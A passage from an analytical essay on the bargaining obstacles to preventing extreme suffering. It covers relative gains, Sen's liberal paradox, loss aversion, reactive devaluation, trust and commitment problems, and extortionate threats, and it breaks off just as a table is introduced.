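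Grieco expressed this with a formula in which a state's satisfaction is V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain and W is its partner's. Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that such a state may still accept an unequal deal. If it gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, its satisfaction is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it agrees, though it would refuse if k were 1.

Grieco's formula also leaves more room for agreement than the earlier one. If the parties split the gains equally, there is no gap between them, and each is satisfied with its share however large k is. A k of 1 in Grieco's formula has the same effect as a k of 0.5 in the earlier one, and no k in Grieco's formula is high enough to match a k of 1 in the earlier one. States with these preferences can always make a worthwhile deal if they can divide the gains as they like. They fail to agree when the gains come in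 a fixed form that favours one side and the other can't be compensated.

Lieshout adds that a state should compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses. A country that expects a powerful enemy to destroy it will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more.

Robert Powell attributed the problem to states' circumstances rather than their preferences. States may care only about their own gains in the long run and still worry about a partner's gains if the partner could turn them into military strength. Where war would be too damaging to be a realistic option, this worry mostly disappears. By this reasoning, a suffering-focused group that spends its gains on better treatment of prisoners would give its partners little reason to worry, but one that gained territory or weapons might alarm them.

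Hard bargaining alone isn't evidence of positional preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that any division of a good is relative, because whatever one side gets, the other doesn't. Even when k is 0, B wants to pay $1 and A wants to receive $100.

### More than two parties

Snidal (1991) argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. The earlier formula can illustrate why. Suppose A cares only about the gap between its own gain and the average gain of all the others, and B feels the same way. If they are the only parties, k is 1 and they have no reason to make a deal. If there is a third party that gains nothing, A and B can both get ahead of it by making a deal. B's gain then raises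 the average by only half as much, so k is in effect 0.5 and they can agree on any price from $34 to $67. With eleven parties, k is 0.1 and the range is $10 to $91.

Critics have questioned the assumptions behind this result. In an exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco said that Snidal's model avoided the realists' arguments instead of answering them. Snidal replied with another proof meant to show that the result didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco had objected to.

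Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that states compare gains as percentages rather than absolute amounts, and that the number of states now usually grows because an existing state breaks up. Under these assumptions, concerns about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many cases. If a state with 100 units of power and a state with 10 each gain 5, the first grows by 5 percent and the second by 50 percent. The larger state may therefore see an equal split as a relative loss.

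Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still matter where a few states are much more important than the rest. This exception covers some of the cases that matter most for s-risks. For example, Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists were the only two serious contenders for control of the future, and each would have good reason to care about the other's gains.

Rivals who won't make concessions alone may accept a rule that applies to everyone. A farmer who gives up cages on his own has higher costs than his competitors, but if a law makes all farmers give them up, none falls behind the others. A ban that covers all competitors, like the one Britain sought on the slave trade, can therefore appeal to people with positional preferences if it costs them all about the same.

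### Whether sparing victims counts as winning

In the calculations so far, A has treated the full $100 as a gain for B. But that figure is what B thinks it is worth to end the cruelty, and B doesn't receive any money. If A compares only wealth, he sees himself gain t − c while B loses t. He will accept the deal if

t − c + kt > 0,

or t > c / (1 + k). With a cost of $1 and a k of 0.5, A would accept anything above 67 cents, which is less than his costs. Positional preferences about wealth make him easier to buy out, because he likes to see B become poorer.

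If A instead sees the end of the practice as a victory for B, he will want at least $34, as before. If he counts half of the $100 as a gain in B's standing, he will want about $17.30. The surveys and trade experiments were mostly about incomes and jobs, so they don't show which of these is most realistic.

The answer probably depends on what A and B compete for. An egg producer competes with other egg producers, so it has no obvious reason to mind if a campaigner feels her life's work has succeeded. But two political parties compete for supporters, and a party that wins a famous reform may gain some. The pork industry's opposition to the American law on hen cages is a mixed case, because the industry feared what campaigners might win next.

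B may be able to get A to accept less in return by giving up the credit. If A is a minister, she could announce the ban as her own idea, while the campaigners who gave votes or money in exchange for it stay silent. People who care only about the victims would lose very little by this. An organisation that needs visible victories to raise money would find it harder.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Preferences about how other people live can also obstruct agreement, even when nobody is comparing gains. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with a story about two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel many considered obscene.

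| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd likes the book but would rather have Prude read it.

A liberal would say that each man should decide what he reads. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so on this view it is better for nobody to read it than for Prude to. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so it is better for Lewd to read it than for nobody to. Yet both men would rather have Prude read it than have Lewd read it. Whichever of the three options one picks, another is better, either because both men prefer it or because the man entitled to decide prefers it.

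Sen proved that the problem is general. If a rule for ranking social outcomes works for every possible set of preferences and always follows a preference that everyone shares, then giving even two people the final say over one pair of options each will sometimes produce a circle like this one.

Prude and Lewd could avoid the problem by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. This resembles the deal between Victoria and Paul, which was possible only because Victoria cared about what Paul ate. But Prude would have reason to stop reading once he was alone, so someone would have to watch him in his study to make sure he didn't.

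Cruel customs can produce a similar conflict. Suppose one town baits bears and its neighbour flogs thieves. Each town is mildly fond of its own custom and appalled by the other's. If each decides for itself, both customs continue, although every voter in both towns would prefer that both end. The towns could agree to give them up together, but one or both may refuse to discuss customs they regard as nobody else's business, and the bears and thieves would go on suffering.

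Sen's liberal principle is most convincing for private matters such as reading, and what the towns do clearly affects the bears and thieves. Someone who thinks cruelty to others is never a private matter can reject each town's claim to decide alone, and so avoids the paradox. But this view could help the towns reach an agreement only if they accepted it, and people who hold power over victims often say that how they treat those victims is their own affair.

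## Concessions felt as losses

The two towns might agree to discuss their bears and thieves and still fail to make a deal, because each would have to give up a custom it likes, and people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. Premise 4 of the cheap-compromise argument requires that each party would accept something in return for its concession. For prevention to require little sacrifice, what a party demands must also bear some relation to what it actually gives up.

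### Losses, frames and opponents

Suppose campaigners offer a prison governor money to stop keeping prisoners in long-term isolation. Three different things could make this concession seem worse to him than it is:

- Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The governor would pay 10 for the power to isolate prisoners if he didn't have it, but he wants 20 to give it up.
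- Framing is the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. He refuses to abolish a punishment, but he would agree to try out a calmer regime with exactly the same rules.
- Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. He would have approved the plan if his deputy had suggested it.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates and found that, on average, people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains. Many of the estimates come from choices between small gambles, so the figure could be quite different for a government giving up a weapon or a prison.

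The best-known evidence on framing comes from a 1981 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 percent preferred it. People often take risks to avoid a certain loss. This is bad for bargaining, because people who see a deal as a certain loss may prefer to fight for a chance of losing nothing.

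### How lopsided a deal has to be

Suppose A could stop a cruel practice at a cost of c, and stopping it is worth b to B, who would pay A an amount t. Both of them give what they lose w times the weight of what they gain. A accepts if t > wc, and B accepts if b > wt. A price that suits both exists only if

b / c > w².

If w is 2, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. The table shows what happens when the cost is 1.

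| Worth to B | Least A would accept | Most B would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 |

Without loss aversion, A and B could have made a deal in the first row at any price from 1 to 3. In the last row, the range of acceptable prices is still wide and would disappear only if w reached 10. Loss aversion therefore blocks close deals but seldom lopsided ones. In this respect it threatens the argument less than strong rivalry, which can block a deal however large the benefit is.

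Feeling concessions as losses may even make prevention cheaper for B. The Nash bargaining solution puts the price in the middle of the range, which is now 26 instead of 50.50 because each pound B pays hurts her twice as much as before. With a budget of 500, she could end nineteen such practices instead of nine. But an organisation that raised its money to spend it may not feel the payment as a loss. It would then pay up to 100, and the price would be 51.

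Loss aversion also favours whoever already has what they want. Californians said they would support lifting the ban on cages only if eggs became $1.12 a dozen cheaper. If they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the ban may have been worth only 56 cents a dozen to them before they had it, which is still almost three times what cages save per dozen.

People feel a loss when they get less than they hoped for. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists could each get about 60 points from a deal, compared with an average of 50 from a fight. If each side had hoped for 80, both would feel that the deal lost them 20, which counts as 40 when w is 2. But defeat in a fight would feel like losing 80, which counts as 160. An even chance of 100 or 0 is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 160 = −70, so both sides should still prefer the deal. They might fight anyway if they hated a sure loss as much as Tversky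 and Kahneman's participants seemed to, or if they overestimated their chance of winning.

### The same plan from the other side

Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes several experiments from the last years of the Cold War. In one, researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The plan seemed even-handed or good for the United States to 90 percent of those told it came from President Ronald Reagan, 80 percent of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

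Ross, Constance Stillinger and others also studied a dispute at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two measures that fell short of this demand. Stanford could immediately sell only its shares in companies that worked with the South African police or military, or it could set a two-year deadline and sell all the shares if South Africa had made no major move to end apartheid by then.

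Among students who heard that Stanford was about to set the deadline, 85 percent thought the immediate sale would be the bigger concession. The share was only 40 percent among those who heard that it was about to make the immediate sale, and 69 percent among those who heard that neither was imminent. In a related study, students thought less of the university's actual plan after it was announced than before.

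In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found the same effect in a much more violent conflict. They showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that Israel had put forward. Participants who thought it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who thought it came from their own government.

People may turn against a proposal that would benefit them when an adversary endorses it. In 2016, Colombia's government was negotiating an end to its long war with the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla movement. One proposal would give temporary seats in Congress to regions that the war had hit hard. *Considering concessions* (Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz, 2018) tested how voters responded to such provisions. Political Violence at a Glance's *Could Colombia’s Peace Process Still Be Derailed?* reports that 44.4 percent of respondents supported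 the seats when they seemed to be just part of the peace process, but only 31 percent did when they heard that the FARC endorsed them. All the respondents lived in regions that would have gained representation.

The effect doesn't always appear. In spring 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace agreement that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had drafted. They told some respondents that most Palestinians supported the accords and others that most Palestinians opposed them. What respondents heard had no detectable effect on whether they thought the accords were good for Israel or would vote for them. But they may not have believed it, since it only slightly changed their own estimates of Palestinian support. The survey also tested the effect of Palestinian support for a proposal, which may differ from the effect of Palestinian authorship.

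### Suspected costs

Reactive devaluation can hinder a deal more than loss aversion does, depending on what it makes people doubt. Suppose A offers to stop the practice, and B suspects that stopping will achieve only half as much as she had thought. If both still count losses double, the most she would give up falls from 50 to 25, and a deal is still easily possible. It would become impossible only if her estimate fell from 100 to below 4.

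But suppose B makes the offer and A suspects that, once he gives way, B may demand something that would mean a loss of 200. If A puts the chance of this at 12 percent, he adds an expected loss of 24 to the loss of 1 from the concession itself. He counts losses double, so the total feels like 50, which is the most B would offer. If he thinks the chance is any higher, the deal fails. Without loss aversion on either side, the deal would fail only if he put the chance at almost 50 percent or more.

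Premise 1 is about what people actually have to give up to prevent extreme suffering. Even if it were true of every practice in the world, A could still feel a concession as a loss. That loss exists only in his mind, so it can be far larger than anything B has asked him to give up.

### When suspicion is reasonable

An opponent who proposes a deal presumably expects to gain from it, which is a good reason to recheck any terms that are hard to judge. Floyd Spence, a US congressman, went much further, arguing that the Russians would accept an arms treaty only if it was in their interest, so it couldn't be in America's. That doesn't follow, because both countries could be safer with fewer missiles.

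The Stanford students may have been more reasonable than they look. A university under pressure will probably make the smallest concession it can, so its choice of one measure is some evidence that the other would have been a bigger concession. It would have been harder to justify believing that a measure would do less for black South Africans just because Stanford had chosen it. The Colombian respondents may likewise have inferred that the FARC expected to win some of the new seats.

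Maoz and colleagues' participants had less need to guess because they could read the plan. But a clause's effect may depend on how the people who wrote it intend to interpret it. None of these experiments completely separates bias from inference.

One way to tell them apart is to see how people respond to better evidence. A person who is only being careful should become less suspicious when an opponent does something a cheat wouldn't do. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that people often accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't, so even such an act may not persuade them.

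Leaving the decision to a committee may not help either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) found that groups were about as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and the other biases tested.

### Prisoners and ceasefires in 2025

Real negotiators seldom reveal whether they refused a concession because it gave up too much or because it looked like defeat. A dispute in Gaza in February 2025 comes close to separating the two reasons. Under a ceasefire that began in January, Hamas was releasing Israeli hostages in exchange for Palestinian prisoners, and it paraded many of the hostages on stages in front of crowds. On 22 February, Hamas released six hostages, but Israel held back about 600 prisoners it had agreed to free in return. The Israeli prime minister's office said it wanted an end to the "humiliating ceremonies", as well as assurance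 that Hamas would release the next hostages.

A few days later, with Egypt mediating, Hamas handed over the bodies of four hostages at night without a ceremony, and Israel freed the prisoners. Israel had already accepted the drawbacks of freeing them, so those were probably not the obstacle. But changing the ceremony couldn't settle whether the war would end for good, which the two sides never agreed on during this ceasefire. Israel resumed large-scale bombing on 18 March.

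Russia and Ukraine reached a similar limit that spring. At talks in Istanbul on 16 May, each agreed to release 1,000 prisoners, and they completed the exchange within ten days. Each side got its own people back and gave up captives it had to guard and feed. The equal numbers made it hard for anyone to call the exchange a defeat. Ukraine also wanted an unconditional 30-day ceasefire, but Russia refused.

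In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) explain why each side in a ceasefire may feel that it has given up more than the other. The stronger side gives up the chance to dictate terms or punish its enemy, while the weaker side may feel humiliated and fear that the pause will make its disadvantage permanent. The essay is based partly on their work with peace efforts in Northern Ireland and the Middle East.

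Russia was advancing in May 2025, and its government had argued that Ukraine would use a pause to rearm. Pride may have played a part, but a ceasefire would also have taken away a real military advantage. The example is a problem for premise 1 more than for premise 4, because a ceasefire would have spared a great many people but required Russia to give up much of what it was fighting for.

### Making a concession easier

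The arms-control experiment suggests that it helps to have a neutral party make the proposal. Support was 10 points lower when the plan came from unnamed analysts than when it came from Reagan, and 46 points lower when it came from Gorbachev. Mediators can therefore present one side's idea as their own. But Bland and Ross warn that the weaker side may respond coolly to trades proposed by a powerful outsider or to one-sided concessions from the stronger side, even when these would improve its situation.

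Making the first concession can help if it is large enough. In two survey experiments in 2021, nearly 4,600 American adults read about a future Russian leader who closes military bases in the Arctic. When Russia started out stronger there, 18 percent wanted the United States to close bases too if Russia closed one of its nine, and 44 percent did if it closed seven. When the United States started out stronger, a larger Russian concession raised support only from 37 to 45 percent.

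The leader's reputation also mattered. In that second version, about 30 percent wanted to respond in kind when a leader known for favouring force closed one base, compared with about 46 percent when the leader was known for favouring diplomacy. Larger steps did not significantly narrow this gap. Campaigners known for never being satisfied may also find that fewer people want to return their concessions.

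People may also accept a loss more easily if they can see that the other side is losing something too. Bland and Ross argue that each side needs to see that the other's losses are real and heartfelt. In the 2006 survey on the Geneva Accords, about 55 percent of Israelis said they would vote for the accords when told that both peoples felt the same way about them, compared with 46 percent when told that the two peoples differed, though the difference was only marginally significant. Even when told that most people on both sides opposed the accords, 52 percent said they would vote for them. The respondents seem to have thought that an agreement was more likely to work if it didn't favour one side.

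Some evidence also supports reframing. PsyPost's *Reappraisal defuses strong emotional responses to Israel-Palestine conflict* describes experiments by Eran Halperin and colleagues, who taught some Jewish Israelis to change their feelings about a situation by thinking about it differently. Those taught this became more supportive of conciliatory policies towards Palestinians, and a second study still found an effect five months later. The first study had only 39 participants, and the people who most need such training may be the least willing to take it.

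Nelson Mandela changed what white South Africans expected to lose by making concessions. Bland and Ross point out that he refused every proposal that would have preserved white rule, but kept talking about the place white people would have in the new South Africa. This made it easier for them to give up power, because they had less reason to fear what would follow.

Campaigners against cruelty could try to reassure farmers in the same way, by promising not to ask for more once a reform has passed, but they may not want to keep that promise. The American pork industry had some reason to fear what would follow a law on hen cages, since California's Proposition 12 also banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows.

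## Whether moral trades are made and kept

The first half of premise 5 assumes that people can make moral trades and keep them. A deal to prevent extreme suffering may benefit every party and still not help the victims, because the parties don't trust each other enough to make it or because one of them breaks it after being paid. For example, a farmer who would accept one reform if campaigners promised to seek no others has to decide whether to believe them.

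### Two kinds of trust

Ord argues that each party to a moral trade needs both factual trust, which is confidence that the other side will do what it promised, and counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done it without the trade.

Buying apples takes little trust, because the buyer can see the apples and the greengrocer clearly wasn't going to give them away. Victoria's deal with Paul takes much more. She can't watch what he eats for years, and she has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian without her donations, which Paul himself may not know.

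A lack of factual trust has several remedies. Paul can ask to see Victoria's donation receipts, and if either can end the deal after catching the other cheating, both have a reason to keep the deal going. They could also each deposit money with a third party and lose it if they break their word. If keeping a promise costs 10 and there is a one in twenty chance that anyone would notice a breach, a deposit of more than 200 should be enough to keep a risk-neutral person honest.

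Deposits don't help with counterfactual trust, because a judge can find out what Paul ate but not what he would have eaten without the trade. The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) gives the example of a man who wants payment for not adding a second storey that would block his neighbour's view of the sea. If he really wants the storey, but the neighbour values the view more, both gain from the deal. But, like the people who pretended to be sadists in the earlier example, he may have proposed the storey only to get paid, which is close to extortion.

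The same problem arises with cruel practices that are about to end. A regime that can no longer afford to run a prison has a strong incentive to ask for payment to close it. The buyer then spends money that might have helped other prisoners on a prison that would have closed anyway.

Some moral views make people easier to trust. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, people should break a promise if they can do so without penalty or damage to their reputation. Someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong is a safer partner. This could be a problem for suffering-focused groups whose members are consequentialists, because a farmer might well doubt that they would keep a promise to leave him alone if breaking it would spare more animals.

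### Why deals fail when both sides would gain

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that every side can expect to get more from compromise than from all-out conflict. Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected in a 2009 Econlib post that some people may have an advantage in conflict, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight.

One of Caplan's readers replied that if fighting uses up resources and nobody is overconfident, some compromise is better for everyone than fighting. Suppose side A has a 90 percent chance of winning 100 points, and each side would lose 5 points by fighting. A would refuse an equal split, but both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 88 points and side B 12. A's advantage in a fight therefore gets it better terms but doesn't rule out a deal, unless A enjoys fighting for its own sake.

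Another reader asked what a compromise between settlers and Native Americans could have looked like, given how much the settlers gained by force. The first reader replied that the Native Americans would have been better off giving up most of their land if they had a guarantee of keeping the rest. But nobody could give them a guarantee that would bind the settlers' governments.

Fearon starts from the same puzzle about war and gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to find a deal that both prefer. He finds a third reason, the indivisible goods discussed earlier, less convincing.

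The first reason is that one side may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose a regime keeps prisoners in dark underground cells, and only the regime knows whether closing the cells would cost it 10 or 60. B values closing the cells at 100 and thinks the two costs are equally likely. If she offers just over 60, the regime will certainly accept and she will gain about 40. If she offers just over 10, she has a 50 percent chance of gaining about 90, for an average gain of about 45. So she makes the low offer. If the true cost is 60, the regime refuses and the prisoners stay underground, although any price between 60 and 100 would have benefited both sides.

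The regime can't solve this by telling the truth, because a regime that stood to lose only 10 would also claim that it would lose 60. It might convince B by holding out through months of sanctions, but the prisoners would remain in the cells all that time.

If closing the cells were worth more than 110 to B, she would do better to make the high offer. So this kind of failure is less likely when the buyer cares a great deal about the victims, but she may pay 60 for a closure that cost the regime 10.

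Fearon's second reason is a commitment problem, in which one side would have an incentive to break the deal later. Suppose rebels offer to disarm if the government stops torturing captured fighters. Once the rebels disarm, the government has no further reason to keep its word. The rebels foresee this and keep their weapons, so the torture continues. The deal can fail this way even if each side knows exactly what the other wants.

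Payment by instalments can help. Suppose B pays a regime an amount t at the start of each year and stops for good if she finds that it has tortured anyone. Refraining from torture costs the regime c a year, and δ is how much it values a payment next year compared with the same payment now. Each year of restraint in effect buys the next payment, so the regime keeps its promise only if

t ≥ c / δ.

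If c is 10, a secure regime with a δ of 0.9 needs a little over 11 a year. A regime that may not survive the year, with a δ of 0.5, needs 20. These figures assume that B always finds out about torture by the end of the year. If she has only a one in ten chance of finding out, the secure regime needs about 21. Torture methods that leave no marks therefore make it more expensive to buy a promise that the regime will keep.

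### Fanatics' threats and promises

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics have particular trouble making believable promises. If a fanatic threatens to kill someone he regards as a heretic, the heretic has good reason to believe him, since fanatics have often killed heretics. The heretic has less reason to trust an offer of protection in return for help, because he knows that the fanatic still thinks he deserves to suffer. Althaus and his co-authors call this "differential commitment credibility".

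Their historical example is the pact between Hitler and Stalin, which Germany broke in 1941 by invading the Soviet Union. The pact shows that a fanatical regime may break its promises, but not that nobody will believe them. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of the invasion, so he seems to have trusted Hitler too much. The authors present their idea only as plausible and don't compare how often fanatical and other governments keep their agreements.

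If they are right, the promises that matter most for extreme suffering would be among the hardest to believe. A fanatical government might credibly promise to deliver oil, because it has no objection to selling it, but a promise to treat its worst enemies decently would be harder to believe, because it would commit the government to something it thinks is wrong.

### What Americans say about moral trades

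Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, surveyed about 4,400 Americans on whether they would make a moral trade. In the first of two experiments, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause, which was their party for some and their side of the abortion debate for others. In the scenario, a person called Taylor planned to give $100 to the opposite side. A mutual friend suggested that both give their money instead to a charity, such as a children's hospital, that the respondent had chosen from a short list.

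About 86 percent accepted the deal over party donations, and 73 percent accepted the deal over abortion. Pelc then tried to make the trade less attractive by running a second experiment in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, with only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 of them) and with the money going to park conservation. About 83 percent still accepted, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones.

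In the first experiment, Pelc also asked everyone, including those who had accepted, what their main concern about the deal would be.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals about political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| Agreeing would betray the respondent's beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| The respondent's side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
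| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical concerns outweigh moral ones. That is true of party donations, but for abortion the two moral objections together come to 29 percent, more than the share who distrusted Taylor. People became less willing to trade after reading that members of Congress trade votes. This effect was stronger among people who judged acts by duty rather than by results, so Pelc suspects that the comparison made the trade seem taboo.

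The list of concerns didn't include dislike of the other side. Pelc tested for it indirectly in the second experiment by describing the opponent as either moderate or strongly committed. Acceptance rates were almost the same, at 82 and 83 percent. Pelc suggests that people disliked dealing with a committed opponent but also thought they had more to gain from stopping one, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

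It is also unclear whether making a trade improves relations. People who heard that the opponent had agreed were slightly more tolerant of the other party, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a later version of the paper, however, says in its abstract that trading may itself foster political tolerance.

The high acceptance rates are encouraging, but the money was imaginary, and many respondents may never have wanted to give $100 to a party. For them, the deal only moved the money to a better cause. Many deals to prevent extreme suffering would also require people to give up a profitable business or a way of staying in power, which this one did not.

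### Swapping votes and cancelling donations

Some people have tried to make such trades in practice. In the 2000 US presidential election, many supporters of Ralph Nader, who had no chance of winning, preferred the Democrat Al Gore to the Republican George W. Bush. A Nader supporter in a closely contested state could agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might affect the result, without reducing the national total Nader needed to qualify for federal funding.

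According to Ord, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair helped thousands of people make offers to swap votes in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that honest vote swapping without payment was protected speech. A few thousand traders were a tiny share of the more than 100 million people who voted in each election. Because the ballot was secret, traders could not check how their partners had voted and had to take their word for it. They may have trusted each other more easily because both sides wanted Bush to lose.

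Cancelling opposing donations avoids some of these difficulties, because a website can hold both sides' money. Eric Zolt, a law professor, set up one such site, Repledge, before the 2012 election. He asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for guidance, but its members split 3–3, and the site closed before anyone could trade.

FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015) approved a plan by the site Repledge for the next presidential election. If members pledged $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other, $1,400 would go to charities and the remaining $300 to the first candidate. The site would charge members' cards only after matching the pledges, so nobody would have to trust an opponent to pay. Pelc says Repledge never ran because it lacked funds. Its founder had put the cost at about $2 million, while the two sides raised about $2.75 billion in the 2024 presidential race.

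Eric Neyman, then a graduate student, proposed a similar platform in 2020 in *Getting money out of politics and into charity*. By the following spring, according to Neyman's *Status update*, the project had three people and a name, Pact, but was far from resolving its legal problems. The project later ended, mostly because it was nobody's first priority. A newer platform, the Double Impact Project, accepts donations, but the forum post *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project* reports that it hasn't become popular.

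Commenters on that post point out two ways to exploit such a platform. Someone who cares only about charity can pledge to whichever party is behind, so that an opponent's donation goes to charity too. A partisan can also give directly to a campaign. If each side had pledged $1 billion and all of it cancelled out, a direct gift of $1 million would be the only money either campaign had to spend. The platform can't prevent such gifts because it controls only the money it holds.

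The failure of these projects is weak evidence that people are unwilling to trade, since Repledge never gave anyone the chance to trade. But it shows that a trade many people say they would accept may not happen if nobody has enough reason to organise it. That is a problem for victims of extreme suffering, who can't organise a trade themselves.

Governments and large charities have had more success. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon. According to Pelc, more than 140 similar deals have followed. Norway pays Brazil to reduce deforestation. But forests are much easier to monitor than prison cells, because satellites can show whether the trees are still standing.

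### Contracts enforced by AI

Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI will make negotiation easy and contracts unbreakable, which would remove many of these obstacles. For example, Neyman's platform would no longer need a person willing to make it their first priority.

AI might also help with private information. Suppose the regime with the underground cells let an AI inspect its accounts and tell B only whether an offer covered the cost of closing them. B could then avoid offering too little, and the regime wouldn't have to reveal anything else. But this would work only if both sides trusted the AI and the regime couldn't hide or fake its accounts. Counterfactual trust would be harder to establish, because the AI would have to predict what the regime would have done without a deal.

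Enforcement is hardest when one party will become much stronger than the other. Suppose a suffering-focused group gives up its claim to any stars, and a more powerful group promises in return to use only painless algorithms, at a cost of 2 percent of everything it owns. If a breach has a one in ten chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter one is more than 20 percent of what the powerful group owns. Somebody must therefore be able to take more than a fifth of that group's property, and the group must not be able to remove that power.

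The suffering-focused group could keep some of this power itself, but then it would have to hold on to resources it might otherwise have traded. The two groups could instead build an AI together and put it in charge of enforcement before either became dominant. Each would need to check that the other hadn't given the AI a secret loyalty. The stronger group would also have to accept a permanent limit on its power, and might refuse if it expected to win anyway.

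Such contracts may also arrive too late. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any of them succeeds. A state that expects to fall behind needs a guarantee while its rival is still building the AI, but if only superintelligence can provide that guarantee, it won't be available during the most dangerous period.

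A perfectly enforced contract would also preserve a bad deal. In Tomasik's example of the robotics company, the two sides agreed that the company could use the painful algorithm where it clearly needed to. Ordinary laws can change if voters come to care more about robots, or if someone finds a painless method that works as well. Under an unbreakable contract, the company could keep using the algorithm unless the contract included a way to reopen the agreement.

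## Threats to cause suffering

An AI that can make a company keep a promise can also make someone carry out a threat. The second half of premise 5 is that bargaining doesn't itself create suffering. This is false if people prepare to cause suffering only because they expect concessions in return for not causing it.

### Threats, trades and warnings

An extortionate threat is a commitment to do harm that someone makes because the target cares about that harm and may pay to avoid it. To recognise one, ask whether the person would still plan the harm if the target didn't care about it. Suppose B is a campaigner who cares about hens and prisoners, and four people approach her:

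- A farmer offers to give up his cages if she pays him. He would use cages even if she had never thought about hens, because they save him money, so he is offering a trade.
- Another farmer tells her that his hens will go hungry if the government taxes feed. They would go hungry whether or not she cared, so this is a warning.
- A ruler who tortures prisoners to frighten their neighbours offers to stop for a payment. He would torture them even if B didn't care, so this is instrumental cruelty, and what he offers her is a trade.
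- A man with no interest in eggs buys a thousand hens and says he will keep them in cages unless she pays him. He wouldn't have bought them if she didn't care about hens, so this is an extortionate threat.

Motives can also be mixed. If a regime would keep 100 prisoners underground anyway, but adds another 20 once it learns that B pays for releases, only the threat to keep the extra 20 is extortion.

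*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a forum post, compares extortion with ordinary haggling, in which each side threatens to walk away. A seller whose buyer walks away is no worse off than before, but a target who resists extortion is left worse off than the default, meaning what would have happened without the threat. People often disagree about the default, however. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought it was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

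### What a threat can earn

In the earlier examples, the disagreement point was what would happen anyway if the parties made no deal. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory of bargaining to cases where the parties can make threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, so it can choose a threat that improves its bargaining position.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold 50, and Alice can commit to an act that would leave her with 2 less and Bob with 40 less. The disagreement point then moves from 50 each to 48 for Alice and 10 for Bob. Together they would have 58 if she carried out the threat and 100 if she didn't, so an agreement saves 42. If they split this equally, Alice ends up with 48 + 21 = 69 and Bob with 10 + 21 = 31, so she gains 19 at Bob's expense without carrying out the threat.

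*Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) gives a general formula for cases like this, where the parties can make payments to each other. If they can have σ in total by agreeing, and would get D₁ and D₂ without an agreement, the first party receives

(σ + D₁ − D₂) / 2.

For Alice, this is (100 + 48 − 10) / 2 = 69. Her threat gains her half the difference between what Bob would lose and what she would lose if she carried it out.

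Premise 1, that preventing extreme suffering takes little away from other values, doesn't protect Bob, even though the act would leave Alice 2 worse off than sparing him.

Nobody suffers in this example because the two sides always agree. In practice, Alice might overestimate what Bob can pay, or Bob might not believe she is serious. The table adds a chance that bargaining fails and Alice carries out the threat.

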